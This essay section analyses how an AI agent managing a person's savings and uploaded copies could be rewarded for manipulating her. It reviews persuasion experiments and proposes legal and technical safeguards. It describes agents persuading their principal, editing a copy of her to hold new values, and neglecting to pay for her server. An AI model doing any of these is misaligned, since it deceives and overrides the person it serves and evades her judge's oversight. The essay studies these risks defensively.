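Suppose plan X leaves Ada's savings with B, who invests them cautiously, and plan Y hands them to C. Ada values each year of X at 10 and each year of Y at 4. Her AI agent can start Y as a trial and spend the first year persuading her that Y is better. By the end of that year, she would value each year of Y at 20 and still value each year of X at 10. The table shows the totals over five years.

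| Whose judgment counts | Keep plan X | Start plan Y and persuade Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Initial self | 50 | 20 |
| Current self | 50 | 84 |
| Final self | 50 | 100 |

Under the current-self rule, Ada scores the trial year at 4 and each of the next four years at 20. Over H years, persuading her scores 4 + 20(H − 1) and leaving her alone scores 10H, so persuasion scores higher in any plan of two years or more. Under the final-self rule, persuasion scores higher even in a one-year plan, because the persuaded Ada looks back and scores the trial year at 20.

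Only the initial-self rule gives the AI agent no reason to persuade Ada here. But suppose she would have come to value Y at 20 after two years without any prompting, perhaps because she had watched C invest its own money well. Judged year by year, her best outcome would be two years of X and three of Y, worth 20 + 60 = 80. The initial-self rule keeps her in X, which is worth 50, or 30 less. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

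The initial-self rule can reward influence in other cases. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him after he became miserable.

They also consider judging each year by the values the person would have had if the AI had done nothing. In the version where Ada changes her mind unprompted, this natural-shifts rule gives 80 for switching plans after two years. It gives only 68 for persuading her at the start, because the first two years of Y still count as 4 each. The rule seems right for Ada while she is well, but nobody can observe what she would have wanted without the AI, and the AI may be making that estimate. If she develops dementia, the "natural" change comes from the illness, and the rule ignores Jongsma's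 distinction between losing values and choosing new ones.

The numbers also don't show how the AI agent persuaded her. It might have frightened her with false stories about B, or it might have shown her accurate accounts of C's results. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the same mathematics can describe both influence people would welcome and influence they would condemn. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons the listener can examine, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses the listener's ability to reason.

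Later work has tried to build such distinctions into AI design. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences but may need to ignore others, which requires knowing what caused the change. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats how a person's preferences develop as something to control directly. They want changes to rest on good information, stay within limits that guard against manipulation, and have the person's approval on reflection. The last condition gives limited protection, because the persuaded Ada may reflect carefully and still approve.

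Ada could instead say in advance which kinds of influence she accepts. Carroll and colleagues note that their model has no explicit way to express a preference about how one's own preferences change, and suggest adding one. Deducting a fixed number of points from the AI agent for manipulating her would not be enough. Under the final-self rule it gains 10 points for every year of the plan, so a penalty of 50 stops working after five years. A flat ban avoids this problem, provided somebody can detect a breach.

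If the AI agent is rewarded for satisfying whichever copy holds authority, it can get the same reward sooner by installing a copy that already values Y at 20 than by spending a year persuading Ada.

Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal allows an AI system to act only if every cognitive state the person could reach would judge the result at least as good as doing nothing. This would protect Ada's savings from C. It would also stop her moving to plan Y after an unprompted change of mind, since her earlier self would object. And if somebody can edit a copy to want almost anything, the rule would block almost any action, because some reachable state would object to it.

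### What the persuasion experiments measured

These incentives are dangerous only if AI systems can change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI told to persuade them, and rated it again. The most persuasive standard model moved opinion by about 12 points compared with a control group. A month after talking to one of the models, participants still showed 36–42% of the immediate effect. Giving the AI personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, though a short profile contains far less information than years of conversation with Ada.

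*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against people, including 56 elite debaters who could choose the topics and prepare in advance. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters. Of the participants who began by opposing the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it. But at follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

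Changing somebody's opinion is different from getting them to sign something. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions or give money to the organisations behind them. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on behaviour was mostly among people who already supported the cause. So if Ada half likes C, her AI agent might get her to sign an amendment without changing her values.

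Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants read information cards, while others talked to an AI that covertly promoted one option. In the financial experiments, the AI changed more people's minds than the cards did, and more people staked a bonus on the investment it promoted. Its effects were weaker and less consistent for health supplements. In the policy experiments, the AI used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when told to use them, and in 8.8% when not. Using them more often did not reliably make the AI more successful, so counting such tactics in Ada's chat logs would not show whether they had worked on her.

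In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked for 20 minutes to a chatbot that had no hidden goal. About 75% of those who discussed their health, career or relationships later said they had followed its advice, including more than 60% of those given high-stakes advice. However, 59.5% of a control group who had only discussed hobbies said the same, so these reports probably overstate the chatbot's influence.

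In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. They pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to an AI, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice, but the differences were not statistically significant. Yet participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The AI also endorsed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. An AI agent like this might not push Ada towards C, but it would probably encourage her if she were already leaning towards C.

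None of these experiments involved people with dementia, an adviser the participant had relied on for years, or a decision as serious as giving up control of one's savings. Most of the decisions had little or nothing at stake, and Ada has much more reason than a survey participant to resist. The results still justify protecting her from a persuasive conversation on the day she signs. We don't know what daily conversations over several years would do to her, and no experiment has tested how an upload would respond.

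The effects fade, which supports the thirty-day wait in Ada's revocation clause. More than half the effect of one conversation may be gone by the end of the wait, if the AI agent does not discuss the subject in the meantime.

### Advisers, certifiers and written reasons

Independent advice is the protection that courts know best. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords said that when a wife puts up her home as security for her husband's debts, a solicitor should explain the risks to her face to face, without her husband present. Ada's lawyer should likewise see her alone, with the AI agent switched off, and should not rely on the agent's summary of what she wants. But the judges also recognised that somebody can fully understand a document and still sign it under another person's influence. If Ada trusts her AI agent more than her lawyer, she may ask it afterwards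 whether the lawyer was right.

Training might make Ada more resistant. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who had role-played the training of a language model had 0.58 times the control group's odds of giving in to a persuasive AI. If half of an untrained group gave in, about 37% of a trained group would. The result was only narrowly statistically significant, and Ada might forget what she learned by the time she needed it.

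An outside certifier can check things that Ada cannot, but may be just as easy to persuade. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants' sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

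Ada's judge could use the same restriction. The AI agent might submit two pages with its evidence attached, and the judge would check every claim. The judge should get B's logs directly from the company and question B without the AI agent present. If the judge uses an AI to read the files, that AI should run on a different model from Ada's AI agent, since two AIs running on the same model could have the same faults.

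Ada should write down her reasons herself before discussing the question with her AI agent, so that the judge can compare them with a later change of mind. Suppose she wrote at 60 that she feared a copy would gamble away her savings. If she later admits C because she has checked its results with her accountant, she has answered her own objection. If she only repeats her AI agent's favourite phrases, the judge should ask more questions, though people also repeat good arguments they have heard from others.

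Where Ada writes her reasons also matters. Cole Schotz's *The Risks of Using Artificial Intelligence to Draft Wills and Testamentary Devices* warns that people who draft wills with AI may lose the contemporaneous records that could show they had capacity and acted freely. A chat log could partly replace those records, but Ada might not want everybody to read it. Cozen O'Connor's *A Caution About Using AI Tools During Estate Planning* (2026) cites a recent American case to warn that what people tell a public AI platform may not be legally protected, even if they later pass it to their lawyer. C's backers might therefore obtain Ada's private remarks about her family. She could leave her reasons with her lawyer and have the company store a tamper-proof copy of the logs, to be opened only on the judge's order.

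### Keeping the AI agent from choosing its principal

All these protections depend on somebody noticing manipulation. It is safer to remove some of the AI agent's opportunities altogether. Ada might add:

> My AI agent may not create, edit, pause or delete a copy of me, or pay or persuade anyone else to do so. If it is unsure which copy holds my authority, it must ask my judge and give the judge its complete records. If anyone proposes to change or revoke this declaration, my AI agent must tell my judge and must not discuss the proposal with me or any copy until the judge has finished.

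The first sentence needs technical enforcement as well as a signature. The company that runs B should give the AI agent no access to B's stored files or Ada's scan, and should require the judge's approval before anyone starts another copy. B's server bill should be paid automatically from a separate account, so that the AI agent can't get rid of an inconvenient principal by not paying.

The rule causes a problem when B needs urgent repair and the judge is asleep. Ada could let the company restore B from its most recent backup in an emergency, as long as the company keeps the damaged version and tells the judge the next morning. The AI agent could report the fault but would have no say in the repair.

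The ban on discussing changes is harder to justify, because Ada may have a simple question about her declaration and nobody else to ask at that hour. The AI agent could read the relevant clause aloud and call her lawyer. This is less convenient than an explanation and may irritate her, but explaining the clause would give the AI agent a chance to influence her answer.

Even with the clause in place, the AI agent would choose which news to read to Ada and how to describe B's messages. Her judge could compare a few of those descriptions with the original messages each month. A nephew who visits often might notice sooner that she talks about B differently, for example that she has started calling B "the machine".
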